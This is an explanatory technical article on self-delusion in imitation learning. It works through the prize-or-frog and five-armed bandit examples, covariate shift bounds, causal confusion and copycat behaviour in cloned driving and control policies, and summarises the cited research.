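# When Trained Agents Mistake Their Own Actions for Evidence About the World

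## What it means for an agent to treat its own action as evidence

Imitation learning methods train an agent, such as a driving program, a robot or a chatbot, on records of how another person or program, called the expert, behaved. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent has observed, to predict the expert's action. A sequence model predicts each item in a record, whether an action or an observation, from all the items before it. Large language models are the best-known kind. Engineers turn a sequence model into an agent by sampling an action from its predictions, carrying the action out, and adding it to the record the model uses for its next prediction.

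Experts often act on information that the records leave out, so a recorded action is evidence of what the expert knew. A model trained only on expert records learns to infer this missing information from actions. When the agent samples its own action and adds it to the record, the model makes the same inference, even though that action is not evidence of the missing information. Researchers call this error self-delusion, or auto-suggestive delusion.

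### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a technical report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the smallest worked example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A learner gets records of many such games, but each record shows only which box the expert opened and what was in it.

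Here θ is the location of the prize (box 1 or box 2), a is the box opened, and o is its content, with +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. θ is a hidden variable because it influenced the expert's actions but is absent from the learner's inputs. It is also a confounder, a common cause of two variables, because it determines which box the expert opens and, together with that choice, what the expert finds.

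As a predictor of the expert, a model trained on these records has nothing left to learn. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box a, only one location fits an informed choice of that box, and the model correctly predicts the prize with certainty:

P(o = +1 | a) = Σθ P(o = +1 | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

The sum runs over the two locations, and P(θ | a) puts all its weight on the location that matches the opened box.

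Now suppose the learner has to play. It does not know where the prize is, so it gives each of the expert's two possible moves probability 1/2 and samples one, say box 1. So far it has done nothing wrong. But once the sampled action enters the record, the learner applies the same formula and concludes that the prize is certainly in box 1. If it had sampled box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2. The correct probability of finding the prize is 1/2 in both cases.

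Causal inference, in the form that Judea Pearl gave it, supplies the distinction that the model lacks. Conditioning on an action treats it as an observed fact, which reveals its causes as well as its effects. Intervening, written do(a), treats the action as set from outside, so that it reveals only its effects. The learner chose its box without access to θ, so the choice carries no information about θ, and P(θ | do(a)) is simply P(θ), or 1/2 for each location. The prediction becomes

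P(o = +1 | do(a)) = Σθ P(o = +1 | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. If the learner could see θ, the formulas would agree, because opening a box adds no information about a location the learner already knows. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) states the general rule that conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same answer whenever one also conditions on all the direct causes of the action.

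More data does not help, because every record ends with a prize and any further records would too. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* with a stock trader who has private information. Every recorded purchase and sale made a profit, so a model that predicts those records perfectly will also predict a profit from whichever trade it samples, and a larger model trained on more of the same records would do no better.

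In the box game the agent at least discovers its mistake when it meets the frog. With less reliable feedback the delusion can survive. After an action and an observation, the agent's beliefs about θ are one of the following, depending on how it treats the action:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The extra factor in the upper line, P(a | θ), is the probability that the expert would have chosen a if the prize were at θ, and intervening on the action removes this factor.

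A modified game shows how far that factor can distort the agent's beliefs. The expert now picks the right box nine times in ten, the boxes stay as they are for several rounds, and instead of seeing into the box, the agent gets a good or bad signal that is right three times in four. The agent picks box 1 at random and gets a bad signal. If it treats its choice as an intervention, it gives box 1 a probability of 1/4. If it conditions on its choice, it weighs box 1 at 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and box 2 at 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, and so gives box 1 a probability of 3/4, even though the signal pointed to box 2. Each time the conditioning agent opens box 1 again, it multiplies the odds in that box's favour by nine, while a bad signal divides them by only three, so an agent that stays with box 1 grows surer of it even if every signal is bad. Ortega and colleagues found the same tendency to settle on a wrong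 choice when they simulated a gambling problem with five options.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes human drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they can't see on the road. A car trained on their driving but not given the forecast could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice.

### Covariate shift and compounding errors

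Cloned policies can also fail without a hidden variable. Supervised learning assumes that the inputs met in use resemble those seen in training, but a policy breaks this assumption because its actions help determine what it observes next. If a car drifts slightly towards the kerb, the policy gets a view of the road that a good driver's records seldom contain. It predicts less well there, so the car drifts further. This difference between the inputs of training and those of use is called covariate shift, and here the policy itself causes it. Some exposure to it is normal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that a finite set of demonstrations may not cover the full range of variations in a task.

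Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard bounds on the harm. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, let each decision cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's. If one measures ε in the situations that the expert met, the guarantee is

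J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The extra loss can grow with the square of T, the number of decisions in the run. The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that mistake, it may face unfamiliar situations for all the remaining decisions, which can number nearly T.

If one measures ε in the situations to which the learner's own behaviour leads, the guarantee improves:

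J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when one wrong action ruins the run, and the improvement then disappears.

For a policy that errs once in a thousand decisions over runs of 100 decisions, the T² bound allows an extra cost of 10, and the T bound, with u = 1, allows 0.1. These are upper limits, but real problems can come near the higher one. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item and then has to run on its own output. With the same error rate and length, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. Testing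 an agent's accuracy on held-out demonstrations measures ε only in the expert's situations, so the T² bound still applies.

Later theory is less pessimistic about behaviour cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. They proved that with this loss the shortfall grows only linearly with the length of the run, under three conditions. The expert must act deterministically, the learner must use one policy for all time steps, and the policies it can choose from must include the expert's own. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert in normalised reward stayed flat or shrank slightly as the runs got longer. If the expert randomises, quadratic growth is still unavoidable in general.

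A learner that cannot see θ cannot represent the policy "open the box with the prize". The prize-or-frog problem and others like it therefore fail the last of the three conditions, and the linear guarantee does not cover them.

### Self-delusion, causal confusion and self-fulfilling prediction

Different faults can produce the same symptom. Engineers who build driving policies have long complained of latching, where the policy repeats its last action for no good reason. For example, a car that has begun to brake keeps braking.

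Self-delusion is one reason a learner may repeat its own early actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) analysed tasks in which the expert knows a fact that stays fixed throughout a run and the learner does not. The off-policy learners, which trained only on situations that the expert's behaviour had produced, treated their own past actions as though the expert had taken them. A random early action therefore looked informed, and the learner repeated it. The error comes entirely from the extra factor P(a | θ), which can cause it only because the fact is hidden from the learner.

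The other cause is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on an input that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. This can happen even when nothing is hidden from the policy. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so a policy can score highly in training by copying the previous action and giving little weight to the traffic light. This special case is called copycat behaviour. A policy can similarly learn to brake in response to a dashboard light that comes on with the brakes.

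Researchers disagree about how far this second fault is a causal problem. Pim de Haan and colleagues described it in 2019 as a failure to identify the causes of the expert's actions, and proposed a remedy from causal inference. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues replied in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that they could find no true confounder in de Haan's experiments, since all the variables were observed. They argue that the fault is covariate shift, which comes from too little data or too limited a model and is made worse by feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs. With unlimited data that covers every situation and a model able to represent the expert, they say, cloning would recover the expert's policy. They accept that a hidden confounder would hurt performance even with infinite data.

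Their argument holds for the fully observed case, and it suggests telling the two faults apart by asking whether unlimited further records of the same kind would cure the problem. They would in principle cure a policy that copies its last action, although the records that matter most, such as the moments when a driver starts or stops braking, may be scarce. They would not cure the prize-or-frog learner. Vuorio and colleagues, including de Haan, make the same distinction, noting that the 2019 work assumed a fully observed state and that compounding error occurs even without hidden confounders. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise treats hidden confounders and causal confusion as orthogonal problems, although one system can have both.

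A self-fulfilling prediction differs from both faults because the agent's output does change the world. Ortega and colleagues show this by reversing one causal arrow in their example. In the altered game, an attendant waits until the player has chosen and then puts the prize into the chosen box. The choice now causes the location, so P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ | a), and an agent that predicts the prize with certainty is right. The records of both games would look the same, with each box opened half the time and the prize always in the opened box. The records alone therefore cannot establish whether an agent's confidence is a delusion or is correct because its choice determines where the prize goes; that requires knowing how the prize got into the box.

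A prediction can still be self-fulfilling when an agent treats its output as an intervention, because the agent then correctly concludes that the prediction will come true. This leaves open whether the outcome is good and whether it would have happened without the prediction.

### The origin of the idea, and why reinforcement learning mostly escapes

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then at the University of Cambridge, published this diagnosis before today's language models existed, in two papers that reached print in 2010. They began with a designer who has a list of possible environments and a good controller for each, but does not know which environment the agent will face. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) looked for the single agent that departs least, on average, from whichever controller suits the actual environment. They quantified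 the departure with relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

An agent that only watches can use the standard Bayesian method, weighting each environment by its probability given everything seen so far. If an agent that acts uses the same method, it also updates the weights on its own actions. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, the shorter conference version, Ortega and Braun (2009) call it senseless "to use one's own actions to do inference".

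They explain the point with a statistician who models a series of numbers. She observes x₁ and updates her beliefs about the model's parameters, here also called θ. Then she draws a simulated next value, x₂, from her own model. She would never count x₂ as data, because it only reflects what she already believed. Now someone tells her that the source is waiting for her x₂ and will produce x₃ in response. She cannot simply discard x₂, because she needs it to interpret x₃. The right update uses x₂ as part of the circumstances in which x₃ arose and takes no evidence from x₂ itself:

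p(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, θ) p(x₁ | θ) p(θ)

Ordinary conditioning would add the factor p(x₂ | x₁, θ), which plays the same part as P(a | θ) in the box game.

Applying this to an acting agent gives what Ortega and Braun called the Bayesian control rule, also known as Thompson sampling. At each step, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, takes the action that the controller for that environment would take, and updates its beliefs only on what the environment returns. In the box game, it would guess a location, open that box, and not change its beliefs about the location until it saw the content.

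Ortega and Braun proved that the rule converges to the right controller under two conditions. The evidence about each environment must vary only within limits from one run to another, and environments that the agent cannot tell apart must require the same behaviour. Convergence can be slow, because an agent following the rule does not plan its experiments. In one of their examples, a reward comes only after k identical actions in a row, all A in one environment and all B in the other. An optimal planner identifies the environment in k steps. An agent following the control rule in effect picks A or B with equal probability at every step, and needs about 2ᵏ steps. For k = 10, that is roughly a thousand steps instead of ten.

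Ortega and Braun also raised the obvious objection that nearly all existing methods of adaptive control work even though they condition on actions and ignore causality. The most familiar of these methods is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. Ortega and Braun answer that in these methods the agent picks the action that maximises expected reward instead of drawing it from the model of the world. Once the action is fixed this way, conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same result. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point by describing the action as an index that selects which distribution over outcomes applies. The factor P(a | θ) never enters the calculation, so it does not need to be removed.

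The data also protect the agent. A reinforcement learner that opens boxes without knowing θ will find a frog half the time, so its experience will give the correct probability of 1/2. Schulte and Poupart argue more generally that an agent learning from its own exploration has access to everything that caused its actions, so no unseen common cause can link those actions to the rewards. The same holds for recorded data if the learner has the same observations as the recorded agent. Their example is the first training phase of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which used games played by human masters. Both players in Go can see the whole position, and so can anyone who studies the record afterwards.

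The protection no longer holds when a reinforcement learner trains on the records of someone who knew more than it does. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a coach who studies an athlete's shots at goal without knowing when the athlete was injured. Health affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring, so the recorded success rate overstates how often a shot would score on an average day.

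Even data from an agent's own experience can be confounded. Some agents plan with a simplified model that predicts rewards from a series of actions and leaves out what the agent saw along the way. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) showed that any information the policy used to choose its actions but the model does not receive acts as a confounder for that model.

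## Checking whether the training data can cause the error

An engineer can check demonstrations for the risk of self-delusion before training. The engineer lists everything that influenced the expert's actions, marks what the learner will not see, and works out whether the expert's actions or the observations reveal more about each marked item. The risk is high when the actions reveal much more.

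### What the expert knew and the learner will not see

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formal reason for starting with the inputs. Behaviour cloning can match the expert's performance if there are no unobserved confounders, but this is no longer guaranteed when the expert and the learner have different inputs and the demonstrations contain unobserved confounders.

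The list has to include more than the sensor readings. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes a driver who brakes for a stop sign that the car's sensors miss. The sign belongs on the list, as do the weather forecast, the planned route, a passenger's request and whatever the driver remembers from the last bend.

Some entries will be things the expert did not know about either. In another of Swamy's examples, a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter straight while a persistent wind pushes it off course. In the records, a small drift to the left often comes before a larger one, so a cloned policy learns to swerve, and the wind then pushes it further. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats this kind of hidden noise separately from context that the expert can see. The two need different remedies, so it helps to mark which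 kind each entry is.

A variable hidden from the learner can be removed from the list if the expert ignored it, because the expert's actions then carry no information about it. A variable can also be removed if it affected only the expert's actions. For example, some demonstrators may prefer to pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim. A model that starts towards the handle may infer that it prefers the handle and continue. This does no harm, because the preference doesn't affect how the cup responds, and the finished movement is one that a demonstrator could have made. Self-delusion requires a hidden variable that also affects what follows an action, as the location of the prize does in the prize-or-frog problem. The wind stays on the list because it will also push the learner's craft.

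For the entries that remain, Vuorio and colleagues name two warning signs. The first is an expert who acts almost deterministically in an environment that responds randomly. The second is a hidden variable that always affects the expert's behaviour but affects the environment only in some places. In their icy road example of the second sign, drivers who know the forecast slow down along the whole route, but the ice shows only where the tyres slip.

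Sometimes an engineer can recover the hidden fact for a sample of the records, for instance by looking up old forecasts. The engineer can then estimate how strongly the actions and the observations each point to that fact, and compare the two estimates in the same unit.

### The two posteriors over a whole run

A posterior is a belief after taking the evidence into account. Let a run consist of actions a₁ to aₜ and observations o₁ to oₜ, and let hᵢ be everything recorded before step i. An agent that conditions on its own actions believes

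P(θ | a₁…aₜ, o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(θ) ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | θ, hᵢ) P(oᵢ | θ, hᵢ, aᵢ)

An agent that treats them as interventions believes

P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(θ) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | θ, hᵢ, aᵢ)

As in the box game, the two differ only in the expert-policy term, here P(aᵢ | θ, hᵢ). The product includes this term for every step, so its effect accumulates over the run.

Logarithms turn the products into sums and make the two sources of evidence comparable. For two candidate values θ and θ′, each step changes the conditioning agent's log odds by

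ln [P(aᵢ | θ, hᵢ) / P(aᵢ | θ′, hᵢ)] + ln [P(oᵢ | θ, hᵢ, aᵢ) / P(oᵢ | θ′, hᵢ, aᵢ)]

The intervening agent adds only the second part. Both parts are measured in nats, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. We can now compare the expert's actions with the observations by comparing the sizes of these two parts.

### The five-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a gambling problem in which each pull of a lever, or arm, may pay out. In the version that Ortega and colleagues used, one of five arms is best, and each is equally likely to be the best one. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but is imperfect, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The learner sees pulls and rewards but is never told which arm is best. It acts on an average of the expert's policies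 for each possible best arm, weighted by its current belief that each arm is best.

At the start, the learner gives each arm a probability of 0.2 of being best and pulls each arm with probability 0.2. Suppose it pulls one arm and gets no reward. The conditioning agent gives the pulled arm a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the other four a weight of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so its probability that the pulled arm is best is 0.15/0.45, or 1/3. The intervening agent leaves out the expert's probabilities (0.6 and 0.1) and gets 0.25/3.25, or 0.077.

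| After the first pull | Belief that the pulled arm is best | Probability of pulling it again |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, conditioning | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| No reward, intervening | 0.077 | 0.138 |
| Reward, conditioning | 0.818 | 0.509 |
| Reward, intervening | 0.429 | 0.314 |

A failed pull has made the conditioning agent more confident in the arm and more likely to pull it again. The intervening agent responds sensibly by becoming less likely to pull it again.

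Further failures make this worse. Each time the conditioning agent pulls the same arm, the expert-policy term multiplies the odds of that arm against any single rival by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A missing reward divides them by 3. The odds therefore double with every unrewarded pull, and the agent's belief in the arm rises to 1/2 after two failures, 2/3 after three and 8/9 after five. After five failures, the intervening agent would give the same arm a probability of about one in a thousand.

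The average case is worse still, because a wrong arm occasionally pays out. Each pull of a wrong arm adds ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, to the log odds in that arm's favour. The reward signal lowers the log odds by ln 3, or 1.10 nats, three times in four and raises them by the same amount one time in four, so on average it removes about 0.55 nats. The net gain is about 1.24 nats per pull of a wrong arm.

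Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 pulls for each agent, where arm 1 is the best. In one run the conditioning agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times and collected five rewards. In another it pulled arm 2 fourteen times, and in the remaining run it settled on arm 1. In all three of its runs, the intervening agent tried other arms more widely and ended mostly on arm 1. The printed runs illustrate the direction of the effect better than its size, because they are more repetitive than the stated probabilities would normally produce. Even an agent certain that arm 3 is best should pull it only about 12 times in 20.

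### A threshold for when a wrong arm gains

The same arithmetic works for any number of arms K. Let e be the expert's error rate, so that the expert pulls the best arm with probability 1 − e and each of the other arms with probability e/(K − 1). Let f be the feedback error, so that a good signal follows the best arm with probability 1 − f and any other arm with probability f. Ortega's bandit has K = 5, e = 0.4 and f = 0.25.

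Suppose that the agent pulls a wrong arm. Conditioning on the pull adds

A = ln [(1 − e) / (e/(K − 1))] = ln [(K − 1)(1 − e)/e]

to the log odds of that arm against any single rival. The signal afterwards adds ln[(1 − f)/f] with probability f, and subtracts the same amount with probability 1 − f. On average it removes

B = (1 − 2f) ln [(1 − f)/f]

A wrong arm therefore gains credence from being pulled, on average, when A is greater than B:

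ln [(K − 1)(1 − e)/e] > (1 − 2f) ln [(1 − f)/f]

This condition concerns a single pull. An agent that has come to believe in a wrong arm still pulls the right one occasionally, because it copies an expert who makes mistakes. Such a pull counts against the wrong arm twice, through the action and through the signal. An agent that is nearly certain of a wrong arm pulls that arm with probability 1 − e and the right one with probability e/(K − 1). Per step, the log odds of the wrong arm against the right one change on average by

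(1 − e)(A − B) − [e/(K − 1)](A + B)

The mistaken belief sustains itself when this quantity is positive. In Ortega's bandit, the quantity is 0.6 × 1.24 − 0.1 × 2.34, or about 0.51 nats per step, so an agent that has settled on a wrong arm tends to become even more certain that the arm is right. The table gives both thresholds for five arms.

| Expert's error rate | Evidence from one own pull (A, in nats) | Feedback error above which a wrong arm gains per pull | Feedback error above which a settled wrong belief sustains itself |
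|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.58 | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 2.77 | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 1.79 | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 0.98 | 17.9% | 27.3% |
| 80% | 0 | never | never |

An expert who is wrong 80% of the time is choosing among the five arms at random, so the choice gives no information about which arm is right. Copying a good expert in this way is much more dangerous. If the expert is right nine times in ten, feedback that is wrong only one time in thirty is enough to keep the agent on a wrong arm.

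More arms also increase the risk, because an informed choice among many arms is stronger evidence than one among few. With 100 arms and an expert error rate of 40%, each pull adds about 5 nats in favor of the pulled arm, so the agent's belief in a wrong arm grows on average with each pull once the feedback error rate exceeds about 0.6%.

Vuorio and colleagues mapped the same trade-off by varying the noise of the expert and the environment in this bandit, and found that the conditioning policy matched the expert only where the expert's noise exceeded the environment's. Error rates are a poor guide to which is larger. Ortega's expert errs 40% of the time and the feedback only 25%, yet the wrong arm still gains support. One reason is that a choice among five arms can carry more information than yes-or-no feedback. The other is that the agent's own pull always counts in favour of the arm it pulled,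 while the feedback is sometimes wrong.

### Comparison with the sharp transitions in experiments

Swamy and colleagues ran this bandit with five arms for many combinations of expert error and feedback error. They compared a learner that conditioned on its own actions with one that did not, over 2,000 steps and 100 trials per setting. A learner succeeded if its chance of picking the right arm came close to the expert's. The learner that did not condition on its own actions succeeded everywhere except at a feedback error of exactly 50%, where the feedback carries no information and no method could work. The learner that did condition on them succeeded in some regions and failed in others, with abrupt boundaries between them. Swamy and colleagues describe the effect as extremely sensitive to the settings and hard to predict.

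The calculation explains why the change is abrupt. Near the threshold, a slight change in either error rate can turn a small average loss of credence per step into a small average gain. Over 2,000 steps, a gain of only 0.1 nats per step adds up to 200 nats. If random variation is as large as in Ortega's bandit, its standard deviation over the same period is about 60 nats. A short trial could therefore easily miss a drift that decides the outcome of a long one.

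It also explains the kind of failure they saw. In one setting, the conditioning learner kept repeating its first arm and was right in only a fifth of the runs, no better than chance. With an expert error of 10% and a feedback error of 25%, the agent still assigns a 75% probability to the arm it happened to choose being the right one after a single unrewarded pull. Later feedback is then unlikely to reverse that belief.

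The conditioning learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback errors when the expert was noisier, as the threshold predicts. Swamy and colleagues explain this by less covariate shift, since a noisy expert's runs look more like those of an uninformed learner. The two explanations are compatible, because an expert who acts more randomly produces actions that are weaker evidence and that differ less from the learner's own.

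The overall pattern matches, but the exact boundaries should differ. Swamy and colleagues made their learners play a different arm at random, at the same rate as the expert's errors. These extra pulls lead a mistaken learner to the right arm more often, so it should tolerate somewhat noisier feedback than the table shows. The formula also assumes that feedback is equally reliable for every arm and that the best arm stays the same. For a driving or robot policy, it offers a way to think about the data, but the numbers would have to come from the records.

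### When the error is negligible

Self-delusion cannot occur if every influence on the expert's actions is among the learner's inputs, though copycat behaviour and covariate shift still can.

Self-delusion is also harmless when the observations soon reveal the hidden variable. Ortega and colleagues note that in many domains the observations are enough to identify the task. A robot that can see whether it is holding a screwdriver or a sponge hardly needs to infer its task from its own movements. Once the observations make θ nearly certain, the expert-policy term can do little to change the agent's estimate of it.

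It matters how soon the learner gets useful observations. In Swamy's stop-sign example, the car might infer the sign after watching the other cars slow down for a few moments. Until then, no learner can do well, and its early actions become part of the history it uses later. A conditioning learner may have already drawn its conclusion from those actions before the useful observations arrive.

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) analyses how quickly observations can resolve a learner's uncertainty about the state of its environment. The learner copies an expert that sees the full state of a simulator, while its own observations are misleading with a small probability δ. If the state changes deterministically, the learner can combine successive observations, and its uncertainty shrinks exponentially. A learner that acts on the correct beliefs then falls short of the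 expert by a total at most proportional to δ, however long the run. If the state changes randomly, old observations go out of date. In the worst case, the gap between the expert's behaviour and the closest the learner can get to it grows in proportion to δ times the number of steps, until it reaches its maximum.

These results describe how much missing information hurts a learner that handles its own actions correctly. Song and colleagues note that cloning would learn a different policy because of latching, although it might satisfy the same guarantee in the deterministic case. Their analysis suggests checking a dataset for how long the hidden variable stays the same as well as how clearly it shows. A robot's motor fault that lasts all day leaves time for evidence to build up, but a pedestrian's intention may change before the car has inferred it.

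Uncertainty about the hidden variable matters only if the expert would act differently depending on its value. According to *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024), copying a better-informed expert can fail because both the state can remain highly uncertain even given the full history and the expert's actions can differ greatly between the states that remain possible. If the expert would brake in all of those states, the learner can brake without knowing which one is real.

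An expert who acts more consistently in similar situations is therefore easier to copy. Song and colleagues tested this by training experts to control a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog with different amounts of random disturbance in the motors. They then trained learners to copy each expert in an environment with a fixed amount of disturbance. Learners that copied some of the experts trained with more disturbance than this did better than learners that copied the expert trained with the same amount. The advantage disappeared when the environment had no disturbance. Song and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

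A noisy expert reduces self-delusion more directly, because each action is weaker evidence about the hidden variable θ. But a learner that successfully copies a noisy expert also copies its mistakes. If the expert's actions reveal nothing about θ, the learner can safely condition on them but can't use them to infer θ.

Training can use an informed expert without that drawback. The drawback depends on who chose the actions in the history that the model reads, and the expert who supplies the training targets need not choose them. In an experiment in *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), an expert that knew the best arm of a bandit supplied the correct answer at each step, while policies that did not know it chose the pulls in the history. Some of these policies pulled arms at random and others used Thompson sampling, the same method as Ortega and Braun's control rule. A transformer, the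 type of neural network behind most language models, learned to act much like Thompson sampling for about the first 30 steps, even when all the pulls in its training histories were random.

We can see why this is safe from the two posteriors. The policies that produced the histories had no access to θ except through earlier rewards, so their actions added no evidence about it, and training did not push the model to treat actions as evidence. The mismatch between the training histories and the model's own still caused a covariate shift problem, and performance fell as the policies behind the histories became less like the expert.

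### Why more data and larger models do not remove it

More records do not help the prize-or-frog learner, and they do not help in longer runs either if the observations reveal the hidden variable slowly. The best possible prediction of the expert's next action uses the earlier actions as evidence, so more data and a larger model only make the learner behave more like the conditioning agent.

Vuorio and colleagues tested this on Ortega's bandit. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, on expert runs of 100 pulls each. Each of the 5,000 updates used 100 new runs, for a total of half a million. The trained network closely matched the conditioning policy on the expert's runs. It still matched that policy when it chose the arms itself, so it did much worse than the expert.

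They found the same pattern in three simulated control tasks with unlimited expert data. In one, a spacecraft's left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. They made the environments somewhat random so that the expert's actions were the easier clue to the hidden variable. The cloned policies performed far worse than policies trained the same way but given that variable.

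Searching a very large dataset for records that match the learner's own choices does not correct the error. If the learner pulls arm 3, for example, it could continue its training run with a recorded run that begins with arm 3. Ortega and colleagues explain that this fails even if the dataset contains every possible sequence, because the matching record may come from a task with a different best arm. In their bandit, arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of the records that begin with it, so the first pull in those records gives a reward 55% of the time. For a learner choosing blindly, arm 3 is best only 20% of the time and gives a reward 35% of the time. A larger dataset would give a more precise estimate of the 55% rather than the 35% the learner needs.

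The records may still contain enough information for a different method. If each demonstration is long enough to show what every action does, a model can learn how the environment behaves separately from how the expert behaves, which ordinary cloning does not do no matter how many records it has. Vuorio and colleagues prove that infinitely long demonstrations of this kind are sufficient under their assumptions.

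Experiments on longer runs also suggest that missing information is a more basic problem than a shortage of examples. Song and colleagues cloned experts that, unlike the learners, could see the full simulator state, and varied the run length from 50 to 450 steps. The shortfall in normalised reward, adjusted for prediction error, grew strongly with run length. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks with learners that could represent the expert's policy. Song and colleagues conclude that the learner's inability to represent the expert may be the more fundamental cause of growing losses.

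However, failure on unlimited data does not prove that a hidden variable caused it. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) introduces simulated robot tasks with scripted demonstrators that can supply new data continuously. The scripts randomly vary the grasp, speed and path of each movement to resemble human demonstrations. These choices are hidden from the learner, but they affect the objects only through the robot's movements, so they resemble the cup-grasping preference more than the location of the prize. A perfect model of the whole history should be able to copy such demonstrators without self-delusion.

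When Park and Levine gave their policies a history of 24 earlier states, the policies predicted the demonstrations better but sometimes performed worse at the task. Overfitting could not explain this, because the supply of training data was unlimited. They suggest that the policies may have learned to repeat the previous action, or that longer inputs make unfamiliar situations more likely. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

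## Testing a cloned policy for reliance on its own past actions

The usual sign of copycat behaviour is the pattern Park and Levine found, in which more input improves a policy's predictions but worsens its performance. To test for it, an engineer trains two policies that differ only in their inputs, measures each one's error on held-out demonstrations, and then compares how well they perform when they act. If the policy with more inputs predicts better but performs worse, it probably relies on information that is no longer a good guide once its own actions replace the expert's.

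Held-out demonstrations alone can't expose the fault. The expert chose every previous action in them, so copying the previous action works as well there as it did in training.

### Better predictions and worse driving

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by cloning the game's own navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames. Two policies had the same architecture and saw the road from above, but only one also received the car's past positions. The policies then drove in places not in the training data, and the game took over whenever a car stayed stuck for 30 seconds.

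| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better, but it collided about twice as often and drove little more than half as far between interventions. The error margins on the collision figures overlap, though the policy with history did worse on all three driving measures.

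### The brake light and the search for the right inputs

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) used these figures to argue that the problem is common, and explained it with the example of a brake light. Two policies with the same architecture and data learn to drive. One sees an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the masked policy drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the unmasked policy has learned to brake only when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after braking starts, that policy never starts to brake for a pedestrian.

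Adding the previous action to the inputs of standard control tasks reproduced this effect. In MountainCar, where a weak engine has to get a car up a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the previous action was one more number in the input. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it was a small symbol on the screen. The comparison policies got random noise instead of the extra number, or a screen without the symbol. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the comparison policies approached the expert's reward, while the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower held-out error than the comparison policy but scored fewer points.

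De Haan and colleagues tried to identify the inputs the expert used in MountainCar by searching the records statistically, but this failed. Taken alone, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Standard causal discovery methods measure how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs added less than 0.03 bits, so the test would have rejected the real causes as well. In MountainCar, the previous state and action fully determine the current state, so the current state can add no further information. The same is partly true of many robot and driving tasks.

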